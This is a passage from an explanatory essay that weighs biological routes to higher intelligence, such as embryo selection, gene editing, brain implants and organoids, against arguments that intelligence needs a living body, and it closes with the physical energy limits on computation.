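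None of this is inevitable, because exact copying removes the accidental mutations that evolution relies on. At present, companies also decide which models to train, release and retire, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. But dog breeders have produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked flat faces. If digital minds ever controlled their own copying, companies would no longer make these choices, and the versions that made the most copies would become the most common whether or not anyone wanted them. Minsky himself warned people to be careful with anything that can copy itself, including human beings.

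## How far could biological brains be improved?

Most people now have access to surgery and more than enough food, so some of the conditions that kept brains from growing no longer apply. If this lets people keep getting cleverer, an intelligence could go on improving itself in living tissue, and the move to technology in step 4 wouldn't follow. Whether it does follow depends on how large the biological improvements are and how long each one takes.

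### Drugs, food and schooling

Stimulants improve healthy people's thinking only slightly. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials that compared single doses with a placebo. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, raised scores on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised them by 0.21. A *standard deviation* measures how widely scores spread. On an IQ test it is 15 points, so these effects are equivalent to two or three IQ points while the drug is active.

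Stimulants may also make people work harder without working better. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The volunteers put in more effort on the drugs but tended to pack less valuable bags. *SRG 4*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarizes his view that such drugs are "probably not very" promising.

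Better conditions in childhood do more. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. Average scores also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, an average person from a century earlier would score about 70 today, close to the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. That is hard to believe, so part of the rise must be in skill at the tests themselves. Schooling and nutrition also help less once children have enough of them.

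### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and can test a few cells from each embryo before implanting one. A company can then use the DNA to calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ.

An embryo picked at random will, on average, have the average score for that couple. The best of *n* embryos should beat it by

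gain = σ × *i*(*n*).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among the couple's embryos, and *i*(*n*) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It grows slowly because each added embryo is less likely than the last to have the highest predicted IQ so far. The eleventh has a one in eleven chance of doing so, and even then it usually raises the maximum only slightly.

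Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points in predicted IQ among each couple's embryos. That value follows if common genetic variants account for half the variation in IQ, half of that variation occurs between siblings, and the genetic score used to rank embryos captures all of it, since IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. Choosing the best of ten embryos then adds 11.5 points on average.

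Real scores are imperfect, and for them σ is 15 × *r*/√2, where *r* is how strongly the score is linked with IQ when researchers compare siblings. Siblings share a home, so differences in parents' education can't inflate *r*. The developers of one commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings and found an *r* of about 0.36 on a reasoning test that takes a few minutes. They argue that such a short test is a noisy measure of intelligence, and that *r* is about 0.45 after correcting for the noise. The table uses the corrected figure.

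| Embryos to choose from | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | Gain with the commercial score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.4 points |

Genetic predictors of intelligence have improved quickly. In 2019 the expected gain for a typical IVF patient was about 2.5 IQ points. In 2025 the company Herasight began selling a predictor that Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes as worth six to nine. The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. His *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, in The Infinitesimal, puts the gain from ten embryos at six points even with the best predictor that current methods could produce. Herasight's predictor gives 5.8 points without its correction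 for a noisy test, so much of the disagreement may depend on whether that correction is right. Herasight keeps its method secret, so the correction is hard for others to check.

Few patients will get the full gain. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, notes in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that a typical IVF patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When he modelled these losses in two groups of real patients, using the scores available in 2016, a gain of about three points before losses shrank to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If losses today are proportional, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to one or two.

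Ancestry also affects how well these scores predict, because developers build them mostly from the DNA of people of European descent. Emily Merchant, a historian of science, points out in a UC Davis magazine that the leading score for education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. The commercial IQ score, by contrast, keeps about two thirds of its predictive strength among African Americans.

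All these gains are predictions. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes embryo scoring as experimental and says most of the data come from models rather than children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study of breast-cancer scores, reports that embryos from the same couple usually differ only modestly, and advises against using such scores on their own in routine care.

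A few IQ points per child could still matter if every child gained them. Raising the average by 7.3 points without changing the spread would more than quadruple the number of people above 145. But only a small minority of parents use IVF, and Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

### Many generations in a dish

They expected much more from *iterated embryo selection*, a method Shulman first described in 2009. It has four steps:

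1. Test a batch of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within about six months.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then implant an embryo.

Ten rounds of iterated embryo selection would take about five years, compared with 250 for ten ordinary generations. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* estimates the possible gain at several standard deviations. A gain of three would make an average child as intelligent as the top one in a thousand people. Farmers have already used selection to push traits far outside their old range. When Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks and the newer one weighed 4.2. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness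 and heart trouble, and nobody knows what comparable problems such strong selection for intelligence would cause.

The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016, biologists bred healthy mice from eggs grown from skin cells, but no one has produced a human baby this way. Branwen doubts that anyone can forecast when it will happen, and gives the example of human cloning. People once thought cloning was imminent, but as far as anyone knows, it has never been done.

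### Editing genes

Selection is limited to the variants that the parents or donors already have. Editing can add others, and as Branwen points out in his notes on *Embryo Editing*, a clinic could edit a single embryo instead of needing many to choose from.

Each genetic edit would have little effect. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants linked with time spent in education. A typical variant was associated with about 1.7 extra weeks of schooling per copy, so an embryo would need about thirty edits to gain a year. Each edit would also have to target a variant that causes the difference. Those are hard to identify, because a variant can predict a trait merely by sitting near the one that causes it. A genetic score can predict the trait equally well with either, but editing the wrong one does nothing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which profits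 from embryo selection, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) concedes that improving embryos would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" to produce superhuman minds. He hopes and expects that adults will rewrite the genes in their own brains later this century with the help of AI, each improvement making the next one easier. His example is the NMDA receptor, the protein that made Tsien's mice better learners. Since the change may also have made mice more sensitive to pain, he suggests adding a gene variant that dulls pain, though he admits that such fixes would soon multiply.

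Doctors can already edit the genes of living patients. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a fatal liver disease, using an editor they had designed for his mutation in about six months. But they had only one faulty letter of DNA to correct, in an organ that takes up such treatments readily. An adult brain is much harder to reach, and many of the variants that affect intelligence probably act before birth, while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might have little effect.

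### Waiting for children to grow up

A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, replacing the machine with an "ultraintelligent person". If improving people is an intellectual activity, such a person could make still better people, and so on. This version works about as well as the original, but the two differ in how long each round of improvement takes.

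A human generation lasts 20 to 30 years, and people need most of that time to grow up and train before they can improve the technology. About three generations fit between now and 2100. If every parent took part and each generation gained 7.3 points, the average would rise by 22 points. A software team that released a better version every six months would release about 150 in the same period. Each version could improve by far less than a human generation does, and the total gain would still be much larger.

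Iterated selection takes five years, but the final embryo still has to grow into an adult, so a full round takes about 30 years. Any improvements to the method that the selected generation discovers can benefit only later generations. *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had worked, suggested that iterated selection and whole-brain emulation might be the only ways to raise human intelligence enough to shift the odds of getting safe AI first. It left open which way the odds would shift, because cleverer people might be wiser about AI but might also speed up AI more than the work of making it safe. A child selected in 2035 would start a research career around 2060, so the method could affect the odds only if AI development were slow.

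Finding mistakes is slow too. The first baby screened this way was born in 2020. A test of whether selection raises adult intelligence would need thousands of such children and about two decades, by which time the score used to select them would be long out of date. Pearce also complains that genetic trials in general are slow, and he predicts that people will experiment on themselves without waiting. That would be quicker, but people will have trouble learning what worked if they each change different things and have no comparison group.

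### Connecting brains to computers

*Brain-computer interfaces* avoid this delay because surgery on an adult takes hours rather than decades. The fastest ones for communication record from the part of the brain that controls speech. Surgeons place electrodes there, the patient tries to say sentences shown on a screen, and software learns which patterns of neural spikes go with which sounds. A language model then turns the sounds into likely words.

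Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that let a paralysed man write 90 characters a minute by attempting handwriting, and a 2023 speech implant that reached 62 words a minute. At the one bit per character they use, those rates are 1.5 and about 5 bits a second. Sean Metzger and colleagues reported another speech implant in 2023 that reached 78 words a minute, or 6.5 bits a second. Both speech implants got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Since then, accuracy has improved more than speed. Casey Harrell, who has motor neurone disease and received an implant in 2023, has used it at home for thousands of hours at around 56 words a minute, and in tests it got about 99% of words right.

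These results are among the best published by 2026. They are a great achievement for people who can't talk, but a healthy person speaks about twice as fast, and nobody has yet shown that an implant can let someone communicate faster than ordinary speech.

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to get around the slowness of fingers. Zheng and Meister doubt that a brain implant will ever let people communicate faster, because they don't think slow fingers and tongues explain why people manage only about 10 bits a second. They say Musk could just use a telephone. At 10 bits a second, a person might do any one of about a thousand things in the next second. Zheng and Meister suggest that this makes people feel as if they could do all of them at once, when they have to do them one at a time.

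Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about getting information into the brain. Companies have tried to restore sight by sending camera signals to electrodes in the eye, but the patients all remained legally blind. Since people extract only a few bits a second from what they see, Zheng and Meister would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud.

Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in fast ones. He accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits a second, but he thinks implants need to be much faster. One of his reasons is that a device may have to collect a lot of data to find a few useful bits, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

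His other reason is that people care about more than decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each throw conveys one bit. A paralysed player could play by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss the throwing, which is most of the fun. Describing a person's posture alone, with 14 joints, 10 positions for each and 10 updates a second, takes 465 bits a second, far more than 10.

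Angle makes a good case for better implants, particularly for patients who want to see a face rather than hear it described. He doesn't claim that implants would speed up thinking, and he remarks that if Zheng and Meister are right, the part most in need of replacement may be "our thinking". In 2025 Paradromics reported a rate of more than 200 bits a second in sheep. It played them sequences of tones and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The sheep didn't have to decide anything, so this rate measures the device's capacity, not how fast an animal can think.

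An implant could still make somebody more capable by giving them a calculator or an encyclopaedia they could use by thinking. Bostrom objects that a phone already provides both. Eyes already take in more information than people can use, and surgery carries a risk of infection and bleeding that a phone doesn't.

### Brain cells in a dish

Researchers have also begun to compute with living neurons outside the body. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical pulses told the cells where the ball was, and the cells' spikes moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse after a hit and random noise after a miss. Within five minutes their rallies were getting longer, although they still played poorly.

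A team led by Feng Guo at Indiana University used a *brain organoid*, a pea-sized clump of neurons grown from stem cells, to tell apart the voices of eight people. An ordinary program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response to each recording. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, compared with 12.5% for guessing, though a laptop can do the same task with very little computation.

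Growing neurons in a dish removes the limits set by the skull and the birth canal but leaves most of the others in place. The cells still fire slowly, and they are mortal in Hinton's sense, because nobody can copy what they have learned into another dish. Cortical Labs sells a machine that keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, after which a new batch has to learn from scratch. Organoids also lack working blood vessels, so their centres die when they grow beyond a few millimetres. A culture of 800,000 neurons has only about a hundred-thousandth as many as a human brain.

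Adding tissue to a living brain might also improve it. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues put human glial cells, which support neurons, into newborn mice, and the mice grew up to learn faster than ordinary ones. But people already have human glial cells, so the result doesn't show that adding more would improve a human brain.

### Minds that are part biological

Biological enhancement starts from a general intelligence that already works, which is a big advantage over building a mind. People can select embryos without understanding how a brain reasons, just as chicken breeders never had to understand growth. The results would also be people, with human parents and human concerns, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about the goals machines might have. I. J. Good's loop, in which smarter minds create still smarter ones, could run on such people, and there is no good evidence that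 it would soon hit a ceiling. The weakness of biological enhancement is speed. Each round takes a generation, and better genes won't make axons carry signals as fast as optical fibre or let one person's knowledge of Greek be copied into another.

Pearce replies that people could use AI to design their own biological improvements, and he expects them to drive the intelligence explosion this way. Amdahl's law gives an idea of the gain. Suppose an adult could edit their own brain once a year, spending six months designing the change and six letting the brain adapt and testing the result. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the process would be only twice as fast. That would allow 50 rounds in a 25-year generation, far more than one per generation, but better software couldn't speed it up further until someone made brains adapt faster.

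The same applies to a person thinking together with a machine. GPT-6 Astra writes about eight times as fast as a person reads, so a person who reads everything it writes slows it to an eighth of its speed. Reading only one page in a hundred would barely slow it down, but the reader would miss most of its mistakes.

People who check an AI's work don't always improve the result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used short tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, so they may not be a good guide to years of joint research. They do suggest that adding a biological brain to a machine helps only while the brain has something the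 machine lacks.

In a part-biological mind, the brain slows only the work that has to pass through it. If the brain has to approve every step, the whole mind runs at the brain's speed, but if it only chooses the goals, it adds almost no time and the machine does nearly all of the thinking.

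## Does intelligence depend on a living body?

Handing most of the thinking to a machine works only if machines can think. Step 3 of the transhumanist argument is that they can, because the processing behind intelligence doesn't need living tissue. Some biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists suspect instead that a mind needs a body that feeds and repairs itself, or at least hardware that behaves much more like a body than today's computers do.

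### The case for other materials

If a chess set is missing a knight, the players can use a salt cellar instead. As long as both move it the way a knight moves, the game is the same. *Substrate independence* is the view that what matters about each part of a mind is likewise how it affects the other parts, so anything with the same effects can take its place.

This view doesn't require brains to work like computers. *Substrate Independence 101*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that a computer can model both brains and kidneys. Critics can reply that a model of a kidney doesn't clean anybody's blood, so a model of a brain may not be intelligent. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) responds that some properties depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, and a good enough simulation has those properties too. This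 is why a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. If intelligence means success at cognitive tasks, it seems to be one of these properties, since a simulated chess player can beat a real opponent and a simulated mathematician can produce a correct proof.

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, and that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so he counts the emulation as an artificial intelligence. He acknowledges that a software copy will fail if neurons respond to their inputs in a way that no computer can calculate, but nobody has shown that they do. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes of this kind. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that used the same processes. Such a device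 would still be non-living, though it would differ from an ordinary computer.

Minsky thought a copy of a brain wouldn't need much detail. His plan for replacing brains relied on their tolerance of small variations, and he argued that they wouldn't work at all if every detail mattered. Everyday experience supports him, since people can still do arithmetic after three cups of coffee or with a mild fever, both of which alter the chemistry of the whole brain. Cochlear implants are better evidence because they replace a biological part. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 of the cells that send sound signals to the brain. An implant roughly approximates their function with about 20 electrodes, and many deaf people who receive one can follow a conversation.

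An ear is much simpler than a brain, though, and Minsky's argument leaves open which details matter. His own list of things that influence a synapse includes electric fields, hormones and nutrients. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, and decades later nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone. Most details of a brain may well be unimportant, but a diagram of the connections leaves out some that matter.

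### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers describes a tiny device that attaches itself to one neuron, learns to behave exactly like that neuron, and then takes its place. The device moves on to the next neuron, and eventually the whole brain is artificial. Since each new part affects its neighbours just as the old one did, the person talks and acts as before, and can still pass a physics exam they could have passed at the start.

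As an argument about intelligence, the thought experiment of replacing neurons with artificial substitutes assumes most of what it needs to prove. Each substitute would have to release the right chemicals, respond to hormones, and grow new connections as the person learned. If only a living cell can do all that, the replacement is impossible. Even then, a machine could be intelligent in some other way, just as an aeroplane flies without feathers.

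Chalmers uses the procedure mainly to argue about consciousness. If the finished artificial brain felt nothing, consciousness must have either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded over many replacements. He finds it very hard to believe that one neuron could make the whole difference. If consciousness faded, then at some stage the person would, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely describing a colourful sunset. He finds that implausible too, so he concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

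People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But they bump into furniture, while Chalmers' half-artificial person would behave normally. That person would say "I can still see red" whether or not it was true, because the new parts must produce the same speech as the old ones, so nobody could learn the answer by asking. The argument therefore depends on how absurd the alternatives seem, and one can reasonably find them less absurd than Chalmers does.

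### Can a program find a new use for an engine block?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no program running on a computer can have truly general intelligence. Their argument is about *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that the world presents to somebody with a goal. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. The reasoning goes like this:

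1. Living things make and maintain themselves, so events can be good or bad for them. This gives them goals of their own.
2. What they can do with an object depends on their goals, abilities and surroundings, which keep changing. Nobody can list all its uses in advance.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another, either. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that its corner will crack a coconut.
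4. A program can only make deductions from categories that its designers supplied, directly or indirectly.
5. It can therefore recombine what it already has, but it can't discover a truly new use. A general intelligence has to be able to.

They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, all of which follow from the shape of the bricks. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can do things the shapes don't determine.

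Their test case is a robot that wants to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving around at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it couldn't tell that this was useful and that the block's sliding to the left was not. If the solution took several such discoveries, the robot couldn't tell that it was getting closer. It would succeed only by luck. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig."

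Step 4 is the weak point, because categories can be so basic that they exclude almost nothing. A digital camera records only coloured dots, but it can photograph an object that nobody had invented when the camera was made. A program that learns from dots or letters also isn't confined to the objects its designers had in mind. A program can also produce items that nobody could list in full. Nobody can list every English sentence, but a short program that strings letters together would eventually write any of them. It is hard to find the good ones in a reasonable time, for brains as well as programs.

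A 2002 experiment comes close to a direct counterexample. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that score well, to design a circuit whose output would rise and fall in a steady rhythm. Instead of generating a rhythm themselves, some of the winning circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had chosen the goal, but nothing in the algorithm's instructions mentioned radio waves or using the board as an aerial.

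### What the 2026 results add

Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, comparing his research to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. If they are right, programs should do badly at research-level mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI collected problems of this kind from mathematicians in a set called FrontierMath Tier 4. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and it then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

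Either these problems don't require insight, or an algorithm can have insight or something just as good. Both possibilities weaken the claim that programs can't do what mathematicians do. But mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers, so the test can't show whether a program would produce questions worth asking.

ARC-AGI-3 is more like the coconut problem. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what each object does and even what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7%. The two scores are comparable because this one came from the standard software that the foundation uses to connect models to the games.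 The same model scored 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The gap between the model and people therefore seems to come more from trouble keeping track of what it has found out than from an inability to find out what things do.

Roli and colleagues could reply that a computer game is still a box of LEGO, because its designers wrote every rule. The physical world is a fairer test, but there is less evidence from it. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, though they made mistakes. This goes against the claim that robots can't work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar place. But putting a plate in a sink doesn't require finding a new use for the sink. A chatbot could probably suggest cracking a coconut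 on an engine block, but the idea might have come from the 2022 paper, if that was in its training data.

The paper also claims less than its slogans suggest. It accepts that programs may come to have impressive and quite general abilities. It compares the limit it proposes to Gödel's theorem, which shows that standard arithmetic can't prove every truth about numbers but rarely troubles mathematicians in practice. It admits that observers may be unable to tell a good enough imitation of a living agent from a real one, in which case its argument "may be of no practical importance". It still favors its theory because the theory explains more about living things.

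That leaves the claim about goals. Roli and colleagues say that nothing a program does comes from its own history. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights are such a history, since training produced them. This seems right. People chose what to train the model for, but crows didn't choose their hunger either, since evolution gave it to them. The remaining difference is that a crow's hunger helps keep the crow alive, while a language model's success at mathematics does nothing to maintain the model.

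### Must a mind have something to lose?

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) build a theory on that difference. They borrow Hinton's term for learning that is lost when its hardware fails, and connect it to survival. A living cell has to maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings, take in fuel, get rid of waste and keep its chemistry within narrow limits. To do this for long, it has to anticipate what will happen to it. Ororbia and Friston think that perceiving, learning and acting all arise from this work, and that intelligent behaviour can't be separated from the effort to survive.

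The argument that intelligence depends on a living body draws on research into *embodied cognition*, the idea that a body shapes how its owner thinks. When people recall an experience, for instance, they partly reactivate the brain systems they used for seeing or moving at the time. Ororbia and Friston add that an animal's actions determine what it senses next, so the animal helps produce the information it learns from. They also suggest that knowing life is finite gives people a reason to teach their children and make art.

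They conclude only that artificial general intelligence may need mortal computation. If it does, a program that anyone can copy and that has nothing at stake should fall short of the full range of human abilities. GPT-6 Astra is such a program, and its mathematical ability shows that much of that range doesn't depend on staying alive. Self-maintenance isn't enough for mathematics either, since trees and bacteria maintain themselves very well but can't do algebra. However, exams and games are a poor test of the rest of the theory. A better test would be a machine that had to find its own power, repair its own parts and avoid danger for years without help.

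Defenders of embodiment can also argue that language models borrowed their intelligence from people with bodies, who wrote the text the models learned from. Without that text, the models might have learned nothing useful. This is a fair point about where intelligence comes from, but step 3 requires only the weaker claim that intelligence can run on hardware that isn't alive.

Even if Ororbia and Friston are right, a mortal computer doesn't have to be made of cells. They discuss chips that store and process information in the same place, as well as brain organoids. In 1996, Adrian Thompson made an early example by using an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit depended on parts with no wired connection to its output, and it worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip. It had adapted to the quirks of one piece of silicon. If intelligence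 required hardware like this, technology could still support it, but nobody could copy a trained mind, and transhumanists would lose their best evidence that technology limits intelligence less than biology does.

### Adapting at every level

When a gardener starts using a heavier spade, her brain learns a new way of digging. Her muscles also grow and the skin on her palms thickens, without her brain planning either change. When a computer learns, the program's stored numbers change, but the processor and the programming language stay the same.

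Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a system adapts more efficiently when its lower levels can adapt too, as they do in living things. When the lower levels adjust to a task, they steer the higher ones towards guesses that are likely to work. Bennett defines intelligence as adaptability, and provocatively concludes that biology is therefore more intelligent than a computer. He also models a drawback of this arrangement, which is that cells that lose touch with the signals coordinating the body can go back to behaving like single-celled creatures, as happens in cancer.

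Brains also adapt in many places at once. In the Microsoft podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Doug Burger describes someone who fixes an uneven step on the basement stairs, stumbles the next time they go down, and no longer notices the change by the fourth time. Subutai Ahmad of the company Numenta explains that the cortex has roughly 100,000 similar clusters of neurons, each of which keeps updating its connections. A released language model doesn't update itself this way because its weights are fixed.

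Bennett's argument implies that computers will adapt less efficiently than living things, but he doesn't name a task that they can never do. The scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 can't refute it, because they measure a model's performance, not how much training it needed. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, as he would expect, though other explanations fit this just as well. So his objection hasn't been refuted, but a developer with enough data and computing power can often make up for the inefficiency.

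Machines could also copy the arrangement. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) gives two early examples, soft robots and nanoparticles that organise themselves. A soft rubber gripper moulds itself to an egg without any program calculating the egg's shape. The paper also reports an experiment with a related idea. Several rules usually fit the examples a learner has seen, and programmers often prefer the simplest. In tests on binary arithmetic, choosing the least restrictive rule instead led to correct generalisations 2.1 to 6 times as often. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise bases a blueprint for AI on the way cells, tissues and organs each solve their own problems. If these researchers are right, living things have a better design, and engineers can copy it without using living tissue.

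### Doing and being

The results of 2026 are strong evidence that programs can solve new mathematical problems and work out unfamiliar rules. They provide little evidence about efficiency, or about machines that have to look after themselves, but other tests could. Even a perfect score on a performance test wouldn't settle whether a machine is conscious.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a biological view of consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he distinguishes intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is about being something, and doubts that evidence of intelligence is evidence of consciousness. He points to many of the same features as Ororbia and Friston: living things produce themselves, their brains keep track of the state of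 their bodies, and they have a stake in their own survival. But he offers these as possible requirements for consciousness rather than intelligence. His view doesn't predict that a machine will fail at any cognitive task, so GPT-6 Astra's scores are not evidence against it.

Seth also points out that his opponents have more to prove than he does. They claim that the right computation is *enough* for consciousness, while he suggests that life may be *necessary* for it. Both claims could be false. Consciousness might require, for example, a certain kind of electrical field, which a machine could produce without being alive but which no program could produce merely by running. Critics of conscious AI don't have to show that only living things can be conscious, because if computation isn't enough, today's digital computers are very probably not conscious.

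This gives Seth a reply to Chalmers' neuron-by-neuron replacement. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) explains that he sees the brain's predictions as continuous with the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. If so, a silicon part that passed on the right signals might still leave out something essential. Chalmers would answer that engineers can copy the chemistry's effects too, if they matter. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that this wouldn't be enough either, because consciousness may depend on the biological machinery that carries out a computation as well as the computation itself. He calls this the "meat hypothesis". If it is true, two systems could behave identically while only one of them felt anything.

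Not everybody accepts that intelligence and consciousness can be separated in this way. In his doctoral thesis, Bennett (2025) argues that a system capable of certain kinds of learning and communication has to be conscious, so there could never be a "zombie" that did everything a person does and felt nothing. If he is right, some abilities would be evidence of consciousness. But a researcher would have to accept his theory before treating a test score as evidence of consciousness, and the score couldn't confirm the theory.

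Neuroscientists might also find evidence by studying what changes in the brain when a person loses consciousness under anaesthetic, and seeing which of those changes have counterparts in a computer. But an anaesthetised patient is still alive, so these studies can't show whether something that was never alive could be conscious.

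## What limits does physics set on brains and machines?

Step 3 of the transhumanist argument requires both that machines can think and that technology has looser limits than living tissue. Brains and computers obey the same physics. Both need energy, have to get rid of heat, and take time to send signals from one part to another. If a brain already does as much thinking per joule as is physically possible, a machine can outdo it only by using more power.

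### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit. The reasoning behind this *Landauer limit* goes as follows:

1. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Once the computer has reset it to 0, whatever it held before, it has one.
2. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in. For *W* equally likely arrangements it is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one therefore lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2.
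3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
4. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. So *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calculates that a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

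A computer erases information when it keeps too little to reconstruct the inputs of a step. Suppose it adds 58 and 23, stores 81 and discards both original numbers. Many other pairs add up to 81, so it has lost information. If it also keeps the 58, it can recover the 23 by subtraction, so the limit doesn't apply.

*Reversible computing* uses only steps that the machine can undo in this way. The saved numbers pile up, but in 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. This takes extra time and memory, but as Carlsmith understands it, the extra is manageable.

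In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the saving is an illusion because reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything the machine stored along the way. That seems too strong for long calculations. If a program takes in 1,000 bits and would ordinarily erase a billion while it runs, Bennett's method leaves only the input and the answer to erase.

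The hardware is a bigger obstacle. A reversible program saves nothing on an ordinary chip, because the chip's switches and wires waste far more energy than the limit requires. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing for decades, said in 2014 that it would take far more precise engineering than the best devices of the time. Reversible circuits also waste less energy the more slowly they run, so designers must trade speed for efficiency. Frank has since joined a start-up, Vaire Computing, which reported in 2025 that a test chip could recover some of the energy its circuits used, though this is still a long way from a useful computer.

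### The case that brains are already efficient

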